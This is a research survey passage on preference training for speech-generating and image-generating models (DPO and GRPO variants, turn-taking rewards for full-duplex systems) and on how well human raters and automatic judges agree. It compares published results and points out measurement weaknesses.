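Suppose a user plays a voicemail in which a plumber promises to come at 4:15, and asks when the plumber is coming. If Voxtral mishears and answers 4:50, the reward model can detect the conflict with the transcript. It can also judge whether the answer is clear and useful. But if the transcript has 4:50 by mistake, the reward model will probably prefer the wrong answer. If the user asks whether the plumber sounded annoyed, or what animal made a noise in the background, the transcript probably doesn't contain the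 answer, and the reward model can only choose the more plausible guess.

The developers tested the answers on their own questions about recordings of up to 19 minutes. A language model judged each answer ten times, using a transcript and a reference answer. The last column is the share of words that Voxtral got wrong when transcribing short English recordings:

| | Helpful answers | Grade, 0 to 5 | Word error rate |
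|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, before DPO | 83.5% | 3.92 | 6.77% |
| Mini, ordinary DPO | 84.9% | 3.92 | 6.78% |
| Mini, online DPO | 85.6% | 4.08 | 6.79% |
| Small, before DPO | 86.6% | 4.16 | 6.31% |
| Small, ordinary DPO | 87.3% | 4.19 | 6.32% |
| Small, online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 | 6.50% |

Online DPO raised the grades clearly more than they varied between rounds of judging. The gains of about two points in the share of helpful answers are less certain, because that share varied by up to 3.8 points. The judge worked from transcripts, so the test would miss most errors about tone or background sounds.

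Online DPO made Voxtral Small's transcription slightly worse, adding about two errors per thousand words. Mistral AI therefore released Voxtral Small without preference training, and Voxtral Mini with online DPO.

### The same words in another voice

A speech model may answer the same words differently depending on the speaker's voice or the background noise. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, trained models to answer consistently. They made four synthetic recordings of each request, varying the speaker, accent, noise and hesitations, and sampled four answers to each recording. They then used a version of GRPO to compare all 16 answers. The reward combined an AI judge's preference, checks for correctness, a bonus for concise reasoning where it helped, and agreement in meaning between answers to different recordings.

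Reinforcement learning with the varied recordings raised the win rate of Qwen2-Audio, an open model, from 35.4% to 61.7% on requests with hesitations and repetitions. Without those recordings, the win rate reached 50.4%. An AI judge made these comparisons, and no people labelled the training data.

The recordings also varied in emotional tone, which is harder to justify. A caller who says "I can't find my son" in a panic may need a different answer from one who says it calmly, but this reward encourages the model to answer both the same way.

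### People as referees between two models

In *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization* (2025), Zhou, Liu and Cao studied speech translation and audio captioning, in which a model describes a sound in words. One model's candidate outputs for a recording tend to be very similar, so the researchers gave the same recording to two models. An annotator then listened to the recording and decided which model had done better.

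They then applied each decision to ten outputs instead of two. Each model produced five candidates, and all five received the label of the one the annotator had judged. A hundred decisions therefore labelled 1,000 outputs, of which people had directly judged only 200. The other 800 labels had less influence on training. The losing model also learned from the winner's outputs, so it had enough good examples even if it rarely won.

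Because the labelled outputs don't form matched pairs, the method scores each one separately:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $y$ is the output and $|y|$ is its length. Training raises $r$ for winning outputs and lowers it for losing ones, relative to the model's average drift from its starting point. Dividing by length matters because the annotators tended to prefer longer captions.

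With 400 decisions by native speakers for each language, translation improved for both models. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation:

| Translation into English | Whisper, before | Whisper, after | SeamlessM4T, before | SeamlessM4T, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From German | 34.6 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| From French | 32.2 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| From Chinese | 18.4 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

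Whisper may have improved partly by imitating the stronger SeamlessM4T, but that can't easily explain why SeamlessM4T also improved. SeamlessM4T scored only 38.8 on translation from German without the extra candidates, so extending the labels to those candidates helped.

For captioning, 400 decisions by two listeners raised the main automatic score by about 7%, and people preferred the new captions in roughly 60% of comparisons. In one example, the new caption named a jackhammer where the old one said "sharp noise". Zhou and colleagues present this as better perception, but they did not count invented sounds. That count matters because the annotators preferred longer captions, and longer image descriptions often contain more hallucinations.

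### Step-Audio-AQAA: text and voice in one sequence

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a 130-billion-parameter language model that produces both text and audio tokens. One kind of audio token represents speech sounds at 16.7 tokens per second, and the other represents finer acoustic features at 25 per second. The output alternates between 10 text tokens and 15 audio tokens, and a separate network turns the audio tokens into a waveform.

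Fifteen audio tokens last 0.36 seconds, while ten text tokens take about three seconds to say, so the text gets well ahead of the speech. A ten-second answer has about 417 audio tokens and perhaps 35 text tokens, which means the text is complete after about a second and a half of sound. The rest of the sequence is audio tokens, and the model can use the finished text much like a script.

GPT-4o gave answers in the 10:15 pattern a chat score of 4.03, compared with 1.72 when the model produced audio tokens alone. Writing out all the text first scored 4.01. The developers conclude that the text must adequately cover the speech that follows. A 3:5 pattern has nearly the same proportion of text and also keeps the text ahead of the voice, but it scored only 1.03, so something else must have gone wrong in that version.

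### Leaving the audio tokens out of DPO

When the developers applied DPO to every token, the text and voice no longer matched properly. They suspect the training damaged the model's ability to produce speech tokens. Suppose one answer wins because it gives the right train time, and both voices are equally good. Ordinary DPO still trains the model to make hundreds of audio tokens in the winning answer more likely and those in the losing answer less likely, although most had nothing to do with the choice.

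They therefore left the audio tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t \in T_w}\log\rho_t^{w} - \beta\sum_{t \in T_l}\log\rho_t^{l}\Big)$$

$T_w$ and $T_l$ are the positions of the text tokens in the preferred and rejected answers, and $\rho_t$ is the current probability of the token at position $t$ divided by its probability when training began. The audio tokens stay in the sequence, so they can influence the text that follows, but the loss doesn't directly raise or lower their probability.

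This step trains the model's words far more directly than its voice. If two answers have the same words but one sounds warm and the other flat, the two sums nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. The voice can still change indirectly, because it follows the text and the same network produces both.

It is hard to tell how much masked DPO improved the finished model. The developers averaged the weights of three versions in the ratio 5:5:1, with the DPO version given the smallest share. Expert listeners rated the averaged model ahead of Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni in seven of nine skills, but behind in singing and in following instructions about the voice. Their comparison didn't include a version without DPO.

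### What happens when DPO trains the voice

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, provide the missing comparison using VITA-Audio, another model that interleaves text and speech. The first score below comes from its text and the second from its speech:

| Training | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| Imitation only | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
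| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on text tokens, with imitation | 57.6 | 2.91 |

DPO on all tokens badly damaged both the text and the voice. Masking the audio tokens prevented the damage but did not improve on the original model. GRPO on all tokens did much less harm, so including audio tokens can't fully explain the damage.

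Chen and colleagues measured how each kind of token changes the network's weights. The text tokens produced most of the training signal, and on average their updates were almost unrelated to those from the speech tokens. They argue that many weak, noisy updates from the speech tokens add up and disturb the rhythm and quality of the voice.

Their own method, in the last row, applies GRPO to the text and uses imitation to keep the speech stable. The weight on GRPO depends on the scores of several sampled replies:

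$$\lambda = 0.8 \times \sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big) \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}$$

$R$ stands for the replies' scores from 1 to 5, $R_{\max}$ is the highest score, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight rises once $R_{\max}$ passes 3. If four replies score 2, 3, 4 and 5, their variance is 1.25, so $\lambda$ is at most 0.25 and at least three-quarters of the weight stays on imitation. The method also smooths $\lambda$ over time.

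Raters who didn't know which model was which preferred the new version in 69% of comparisons and the original VITA-Audio in 18%. For naturalness alone, the figures were 66% and 20%. Since GRPO did not act directly on the speech tokens, much of the improvement in the voice probably came from imitation.

### Rewarding the sound of a voice

Training a voice directly requires a reward model that judges speech as people do. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five rated examples and tested whether it could judge how natural speech sounded. The correlation with people's ratings was −0.05 on one test set and 0.14 on another. This casts some doubt on the expressiveness scores for VITA-Audio, which also came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the human comparison supports the final result.

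The researchers, most of them at Meta, had about seven people rate each of 6,579 synthetic dialogues. Raters scored intonation, pacing, expressiveness and other qualities, then how human the speech sounded overall. To build the reward model, the researchers extracted the pitch, loudness and length of every vowel and had GPT-4o use those measurements to explain the ratings. An explanation might be that the pitch barely moves in a sentence that should sound excited. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce the measurements, explanation and ratings from the audio alone.

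The result, GSRM, predicted ratings much better than earlier methods. The researchers then used it as the reward for a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and report that the model's speech became more natural. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* takes a broader approach, combining rewards for meaning, audio quality and consistent emotion in a single DPO objective.

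Direct human choices can also improve synthetic speech, even in small numbers. Zhou and colleagues applied their referee method to two sizes of VoiceCraft, which reads text aloud in the voice of a short sample. Two listeners made 200 judgements, and the larger model won 163 of them:

| Automatic measure | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
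| Predicted quality, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 4.35 |
| Word error rate | 17.9% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Similarity to the sample voice | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The small model had often failed on unfamiliar voices. The share of its clips with more than half the words wrong fell from 10.4% to 3.1%, and fixing these failures accounted for much of the gain. The same two listeners then compared old and new clips for naturalness. They preferred the new version of the small model 43.5% of the time and the old one less than 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The new version's lead was smaller for the large model, at 38% against about 30%.

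### Learning when to speak

Older spoken assistants wait for the user to finish before answering. *DIVE* (2026) describes a shift towards full-duplex systems, which listen and speak at the same time, and *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) lists GPT-Live among them. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, was an early open example. A full-duplex model can give a good answer and still fail because it answers too late or cuts the user off.

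In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) made training pairs from the public's conversations with Moshi. They transcribed each conversation with timestamps and discarded the user's audio for privacy. They then used the language model Mistral Large 2 to look for bad replies, including false or unsafe statements, interruptions and failures to answer. A separate program also checked the timing, because language models don't always interpret timestamps reliably.

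Mistral Large 2 wrote a better statement to replace each bad one. When the model had interrupted the user, the preferred version began after the user had finished, with the same words if they were suitable. When the model had stayed silent, the preferred version contained an answer. A speech synthesizer then recreated the user's side of the conversation with the original timing. An AI model and a program made the judgements about these conversations, which came from the public.

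As in Step-Audio-AQAA, the DPO loss covered only text tokens. But Moshi's text also encodes timing, because the model produces 12.5 text tokens per second and uses padding tokens when there is no new word to say. Delaying a reply therefore changes the text sequence, so DPO can teach Moshi when to speak without training the audio tokens directly. Including the audio tokens in the loss lowered accuracy on spoken questions from 39.2% to about 35%, slightly below the original model's 36.1%.

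Wu and colleagues also trained on different kinds of pair. Reply length in this table is the number of words before a gap of 1.6 seconds:

| Pairs used in training | Correct answers | Safety score | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9% | 21 |
| Content only | 36.7% | 67.7% | 27 |
| Interruptions only | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26 |
| Silences only | 39.4% | 77.2% | 89 |
| Final mixture | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51 |

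Surprisingly, correcting silences improved the answers more than correcting their content. There were more than twice as many silence pairs as content pairs, and the preferred replies in the silence pairs came from a stronger language model, so Moshi probably learned content from them as well. Training on the silence pairs also made Moshi talk faster and for much longer, so the final mixture used fewer of them.

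People talked to both versions, and annotators later rated the transcripts. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model did better on coherence, engagement and helpfulness. In longer ones it was still more engaging, but the other results were mixed. Annotators can't judge from a transcript whether a reply was comfortably timed or the voice was pleasant.

### Rewards for pauses and interruptions

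Interruptions and silences need opposite corrections, so training on one can make the other worse. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, used GRPO with a separate reward for each of four situations, taken from recordings of people talking to each other:

- If the user pauses mid-sentence, the model should stay silent.
- If the user has finished, it should answer quickly.
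- If the user interrupts, it should respond quickly to the new remark.
- While the user talks, it should make short sounds such as "mm-hm" where the human listener did.

The last reward penalizes both missed and misplaced sounds. If the human listener made four such sounds and the model makes three, two of them at the right moments, the reward is $2 \times 2/(4+3)$, or about 0.57. For answers after a completed turn or an interruption, an AI judge also scored a transcript for relevance and naturalness. The loss again covered only text tokens.

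The researchers trained Moshi and PersonaPlex, a later model based on it. These are the results with their better set of recordings:

| | Moshi, before | Moshi, after | PersonaPlex, before | PersonaPlex, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts talking during a pause | 52.8% | 46.3% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Answers when the user has finished | 73.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Delay after an interruption, seconds | 1.38 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
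| GPT-4o's relevance score after an interruption, 0 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.50 | 4.53 |

Moshi still talked over nearly half of the pauses, but it got better at both staying silent and answering, so it had not simply become more or less talkative. In another run, leaving out the pause examples raised the share of pauses it talked over from 42% to 74%. Leaving out the AI judge lowered the relevance score from 3.58 to 3.05, so timing rewards alone can make the model's answers less relevant.

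The choice of recordings also affected safety. When Ohashi and colleagues trained PersonaPlex on casual telephone calls between strangers, its score on safety tasks fell from 3.26 to 3.00. They suspect that the agreeable style of the calls weakened its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The score did not fall with the other recordings, which included actors improvising. All these results come from automatic tests, including live conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-Realtime played the user, so it is unknown whether people would find the new timing more natural.

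## How well people and automatic judges rate images and sound

Automatic judges produced most of the test results for models that generate speech and many of those for models that generate images. These results are more trustworthy when the judges' ratings closely match people's. But people also disagree with each other, to a degree that depends on the question, the material and who is answering.

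### Scores, comparisons and reference tests

The usual listening test for synthetic speech gives a mean opinion score (MOS), which is the average of listeners' ratings. Each listener rates one clip at a time, normally from 1 to 5. RichHF-18K's raters scored images in much the same way. But each person has their own idea of what a 3 means. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, note that people also tend to rate a clip relative to the ones they rated before it.

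Two listeners can agree about which of two voices is better and still score them differently. One might give the voices 4 and 5, while the other gives them 2 and 3. Asking each listener to choose between the voices records only the preference they share. Broukhim and colleagues cite several studies in which comparisons produced higher agreement than ratings. They add that pairs built afterwards from separate ratings tend to be a weaker training signal than direct comparisons.

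As with any preference pair, though, a choice doesn't show how good either voice was. Some forms at least recover the distance between the two by offering grades such as "much better" and "slightly better". For *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared sets of images from two systems on a graded scale. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

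$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that random answers would produce. With two equally likely options, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Counting only the direction of each preference, not its grade, raised kappa from 0.33 to 0.41 on one collection of prompts and from 0.58 to 0.62 on another, but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.56 on a third. Including the grades therefore lowered agreement slightly overall.

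In a MUSHRA test (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), listeners score several versions of a recording together, including the unlabelled original and a deliberately degraded copy called the anchor. A listener who gives the original a low score probably isn't listening carefully, and the anchor shows listeners what poor quality sounds like. This works well for testing audio compression, but not for songs generated from a prompt, because they have no original to compare against.

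Under the instructions for *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters listen to speech in English and then choose the better of two spoken translations, with no ties allowed. They then judge five qualities separately, including the match to the speaker's voice, emotion, timing and pronunciation, so the overall winner can still lose on timing. Raters may declare ties on these individual qualities.

### Align Anything: what a single choice leaves out

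Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Align Anything*, collected about 200,000 preferences across eight tasks involving text, images, audio and video. Annotators scored each output from 0 to 3 on qualities such as fit to the prompt and richness of information. The dataset also includes a critique of each output and suggestions for improving it, some written by people and some by AI models.

To measure agreement, the researchers had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of outputs for each task. These are the results for six of the eight:

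| Task | Choice alone | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Answering questions about images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Answering questions about audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Generating images | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Generating video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Generating audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Agreement was clearly highest for plain text. The order of the other tasks is uncertain because their choice-only figures have margins of error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on those tasks to the number of qualities that raters must combine into a single choice and may weigh differently.

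Written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points on every task except plain text. Having to criticise a picture may make annotators check details such as the hands before choosing. But if the annotators all read the same critique, some of the rise would come from the critique pointing them all to the same flaw.

The researchers also used the feedback in training. One model learned to write critiques, another revised its outputs to follow them, and the original and revised outputs became preference pairs. Ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench from 90.0 to 88.2, while DPO on the new pairs raised it to 97.4. The method made little difference for generated images. The Human Preference Score of pictures by Chameleon-7B, an open model, rose from 25.19 to 25.56 with ordinary DPO and to 25.62 with the new pairs.

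The paper's headline figure, an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF, is misleading. On questions about video, ordinary DPO added 0.02 points and the new method added 0.28, a 14-fold ratio that is large only because the first gain is almost zero.

*Omni-Reward* argues that fixed pairs can't capture the variety of personal preferences, so its benchmark supports free-form preferences.

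### How often raters agree

For speech, the largest of these datasets comes from *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its 69 annotators judged which of two synthetic clips sounded more natural, for 99,000 pairs in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. At least two people judged each pair, and a third joined if the first two disagreed.

The following figures measure agreement in several different ways:

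| Dataset | How the figure was computed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K, images (Liang and colleagues) | Three raters' scores from 1 to 5, all identical | about 25% |
| | The same scores, all within one point | about 85% |
| ImageReward, images (Xu and colleagues) | Choices by two annotators | 65.3% |
| | Choices by two of the researchers | 71.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic, images (Kirstain and colleagues) | An outside rater's choice against the user's, with half a point when only one declares a tie | 68.0% |
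| Human Preference Score v2, images (Wu and colleagues) | Choices by different raters, separately for each two image sources | 61.6% to 93.1% |
| Human Preference Score v3, images (Ma and colleagues) | Average "convergence" among 9 to 19 raters | 76.5% |
| SpeechJudge, speech (Zhang and colleagues) | Choices by two random raters, ties allowed | 50.7% |
| | The same after removing ties | 69.0% |
| MusicRL, music | The researchers' choices against the users' | 60% |

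The numbers don't support a ranking in which images are easier to judge than speech and speech is easier to judge than music.

The measures have different chance levels. Suppose 40% of all scores are 3, 20% each are 2 and 4, and 10% each are 1 and 5. Three raters who drew scores at random from that distribution would be within one point of each other 41% of the time, and identical 8% of the time. RichHF-18K's raters were within one point of each other 85% of the time, which is far better than chance but less impressive than it looks because the chance level is so high. Correcting for chance can even reverse a ranking. Pick-a-Pic's 68.0% is higher than ImageReward's 65.3%, but random answers would score 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because of the half points. After a kappa-style correction, Pick-a-Pic gets 0.26 and ImageReward 0.31.

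Agreement is also lower when the outputs are similar, so a dataset full of similar pairs will have low agreement in any medium. Wu and colleagues found 93.1% agreement when raters compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with pictures from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 61.6% when they compared pictures from FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, two early generators of similar quality.

The choice of raters matters too. Ma and colleagues calculate a convergence of 59.9% for Wu and colleagues' dataset, well below the 76.5% for their own. Their measure must differ from Wu and colleagues', because the lowest figure Wu and colleagues report is 61.6%. Ma and colleagues admitted only raters who gave the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, taken from a set that 20 professional artists had judged with 80% convergence. Wu and colleagues sometimes hired people who did badly on their test,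 if they could explain their choices. Ma and colleagues' higher figure may therefore reflect more careful raters, or raters with more similar tastes.

A reward model can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other, even if it detects nothing that they miss. For example, if 81 of every 100 listeners prefer the same clip, two random listeners agree $0.81^2 + 0.19^2 = 69\%$ of the time. A model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random listener 81% of the time.

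### What raters can see and hear

Few Pick-a-Pic images are free of artifacts, so users must often have chosen between two flawed pictures, and PickScore, which was trained on those choices, learned almost nothing from them about plausibility. Users may have missed small flaws, such as a sixth finger, because they only glanced at the images, or they may have noticed the flaws but cared more about the composition. To find out which, researchers would need to have the same people make a quick choice first and then mark the flaws.

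Screen size should matter for the same reason. If a phone displays a picture at a third of its full width, a fused finger could easily disappear. None of the agreement figures above separates phones from large monitors, so they can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

Sound clips are hard to compare because the listener has to remember the first while hearing the second. Broukhim and colleagues suspect that this favours the clip heard last, but they found no study of how replay controls affect agreement. Very short clips may be no easier to judge. In one study they review, on emotion in speech, agreement was higher for five-second segments than for one- or three-second ones.

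Researchers try to control how people listen. In the listening test for *VoiceStar* (2025), a text-to-speech model, listeners could not answer until both clips had played to the end. Both this test and SpeechJudge asked listeners to wear headphones, since a faint metallic sound in a voice is easy to miss on a laptop speaker.

Listeners may judge a different quality from the one researchers ask about. Zhang and colleagues told annotators not to let a few misread words affect their judgement of naturalness, but annotators still tended to prefer a clip that was much easier to understand than the other. The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose word error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points, which cut 79,000 usable pairs to 44,000.

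Most SpeechJudge annotators were native Mandarin speakers, and they agreed more often about Chinese speech than English. With ties removed, they agreed on 74.4% of ordinary Chinese pairs and 61.7% of ordinary English ones. For expressive speech that mixed the two languages, agreement with ties allowed was only 36.3%, barely above the one-third expected by chance if all three answers were equally likely. Zhang and colleagues mainly attribute the lower agreement to the annotators' weaker command of English. They also suggest that the English clips may have been closer in quality, which would lower agreement among native speakers too. The VoiceStar researchers couldn't select listeners by native language on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so they used a rough proxy.

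Expertise seems to help, but the evidence is weak. ImageReward's researchers agreed with each other more often than its hired annotators did (71.2% against 65.3%), but the first figure has a margin of 11 points, and the researchers had also written the guidelines. For sound, Broukhim and colleagues note that accent and emotional style carry social meaning, so a delivery that sounds professional in one culture may sound cold in another. Most of the studies they reviewed used only English or Mandarin.

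### Audio measures that part ways with listeners

Because listening tests are slow, audio researchers rely heavily on automatic measures. In a systematic review, Broukhim and colleagues examined how well these measures match people's judgments. In March 2025 they searched for work on preference learning and audio, and they screened about 500 papers. Of these, 30 (6%) applied preference learning to audio and 157 applied it to something else. Half of the 30 were about recognising emotion, mostly in speech. Nine were about generating sound, all from 2021 or later.

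The 6% is a share of search results, not of audio research. The search also left out "speech" as a keyword because it produced too many irrelevant papers, and it included only the most cited preprints, so it probably missed relevant work. One person did all the screening. But the review's examples of unreliable measures don't depend on the count:

- PESQ, a measure of speech quality designed for telephone lines, correlates poorly with people's ratings of modern speech synthesizers.
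- A lower word error rate went with better ratings in some studies. When developers trained the speech model Seed-TTS to lower it, though, the model slowed down and over-pronounced its words, which sounded less natural.
- Similarity to the target speaker's voice matched people's judgements of naturalness in one study, but not their judgements of similarity and expressiveness in another.

The Seed-TTS result suggests that developers should aim for a word error rate close to a human speaker's rather than the lowest possible. People slur some words, so a voice that never does may sound odd.

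Zhang and colleagues tested several such measures on 1,000 SpeechJudge pairs that were easy for people to judge, in that all the annotators had agreed on them. Word error rate favoured the clip that people found more natural 57.9% of the time, voice similarity 44.5%, and UTMOS, a model trained to predict mean opinion scores, 53.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

### Automatic judges of images

General-purpose AI models do better than such measures, but by less than their wide use as judges suggests. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), an early benchmark, tested them on 5,211 pairs of answers, including answers to questions about images. The best two judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better answer 72% of the time.

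Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, extended the test to generated and edited images, using outputs from 23 models and agents. Each judge saw every pair twice, in both orders, so one that always favoured the first picture would score 50%. These are the results for pictures made from a prompt:

| Judge | All pairs | Both pictures from one model | Pictures from two models |
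|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | | |
| Human Preference Score v3 | 60.2% | | |
| PickScore | 58.6% | | |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | | |

Hu and colleagues compare these figures with agreement of over 90% among people, but the way they chose the pairs exaggerates the gap. Nine AI judges voted on every pair, and the researchers discarded those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped any on which people disagreed or had no clear preference. About half remained, and human agreement on these was 95.6%. The benchmark's pairs are therefore hard for AI judges and easy for people. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was not among those nine judges, which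 may have raised its score slightly.

The ranking of the judges is still informative. GPT-4o, which graded the images in the Janus-Pro experiments, was right only three times in five here. The older reward models did even worse, probably because they were trained on images from much weaker generators. Training on human choices does help, since Human Preference Score v3 started from the same model family as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored almost 10 points higher than that model.

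The middle column matters most for training because group-relative methods compare several pictures that one model made from the same prompt. Every judge with a breakdown was worse at these comparisons than at comparing pictures from different models. Pictures from the same model may differ only in details, while different models often differ in overall quality.

A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. Having GPT-5 pick the best of eight pictures by FLUX raised the score on a separate benchmark from 73% to 79%. The danger is errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. In another part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, judges compared solutions to visual problems, and some solutions included sketches. GPT-5 was right 88% of the time when people preferred the solution with a picture, but only 39% when they preferred the one with text alone. A model trained on those verdicts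 would learn to add pictures whether or not they helped.

Asking the same judge nine times and taking the majority verdict improved the GPT and Gemini models by about one percentage point and didn't improve the Qwen models, so most of the errors must be consistent rather than random.

### Automatic judges of speech

Speech judges have similar accuracy, but it depends even more on the kind of pair. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the 1,000 SpeechJudge pairs, in which both clips are synthetic. They then made a second test from 500 recordings by two English-speaking voice actors, each paired with a commercial clone of the same voice saying the same sentence:

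| Judge | More natural of two synthetic clips | Human voice chosen over its clone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 67.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.6% | 46.4% |
| SpeechJudge, ordinary reward model | 72.7% | 50.4% |
| SpeechJudge, model that reasons first | 77.2% | 62.4% |
| ADV, a deepfake detector | 38.3% | 99.8% |

The detector's row shows that spotting a fake is a different skill from judging naturalness. The detector almost never mistook a clone for a person, but it did worse than guessing at picking the more natural clip when both were synthetic. For the second column, the researchers assumed that the human recording was always the more natural one and didn't ask listeners. If the clones sounded as natural as the human recordings, a judge that split its votes evenly would not be making a mistake.

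The most accurate judge of synthetic speech was one the researchers trained themselves, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an analysis of each of 42,000 training pairs, and its verdict matched the human choice on 25,000. The researchers trained the new judge to imitate the analyses of those pairs. On the other 17,000, they used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the human choice and -1 for missing it. Taking the majority of ten verdicts raised the judge's accuracy from 77.2% to 79.4%, a bigger gain than the image judges got from nine. It still tends to err by rating a clean but robotic voice above a lively one with a little background noise.

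The researchers also used the automatic judge as the reward in online DPO for a small text-to-speech model. On a scale from −2 to +2, listeners rated the result 0.25 ± 0.09 points more natural than the original. Running DPO directly on the human choices gave a gain of 0.16 ± 0.08. The intervals overlap, but training with the automatic judge did no worse than training on the human choices it was built from.

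Later tests had similar results. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) uses an automatic judge to compare generated conversations between several speakers with real recordings on six qualities. The judge agreed with individual listeners 65% to 73% of the time and with their most common answer 66% to 82% of the time. Both measures give half credit when only one side declares a tie. If the three possible answers (either recording is better, or they tie) were equally likely, random verdicts would score about 56%, so the lower figures are not far above chance.

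Automatic judges are also still affected by the order of the items they compare. *M5-TTS* (2026) compared its text-to-speech model with a rival using its own judge, VoiceJudge, which was trained on about 100,000 human choices. Swapping the order of the clips changed the verdict on 23 of 311 pairs, or 7.4%. The model won overall in both orders, but that consistency doesn't show that the judge was right.

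*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tests whether automatic judges respond to simple acoustic features, such as volume, rather than quality. The researchers altered clips in controlled ways and collected 449 judgements from 15 listeners for comparison. One judge's verdicts shifted by 10 to 15 percentage points depending on the order of the clips. When its results were averaged over both orders, it showed almost no preference for louder or quieter speech, so testing only one order could have made its position bias look like a volume bias.

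Written explanations don't necessarily reveal such biases. When the researchers changed the volume, the explanations from another judge, UniSRM, all discussed prosody, naturalness or quality. None included the words "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, decibels or level, so a developer reading them couldn't tell whether volume had swayed a verdict.
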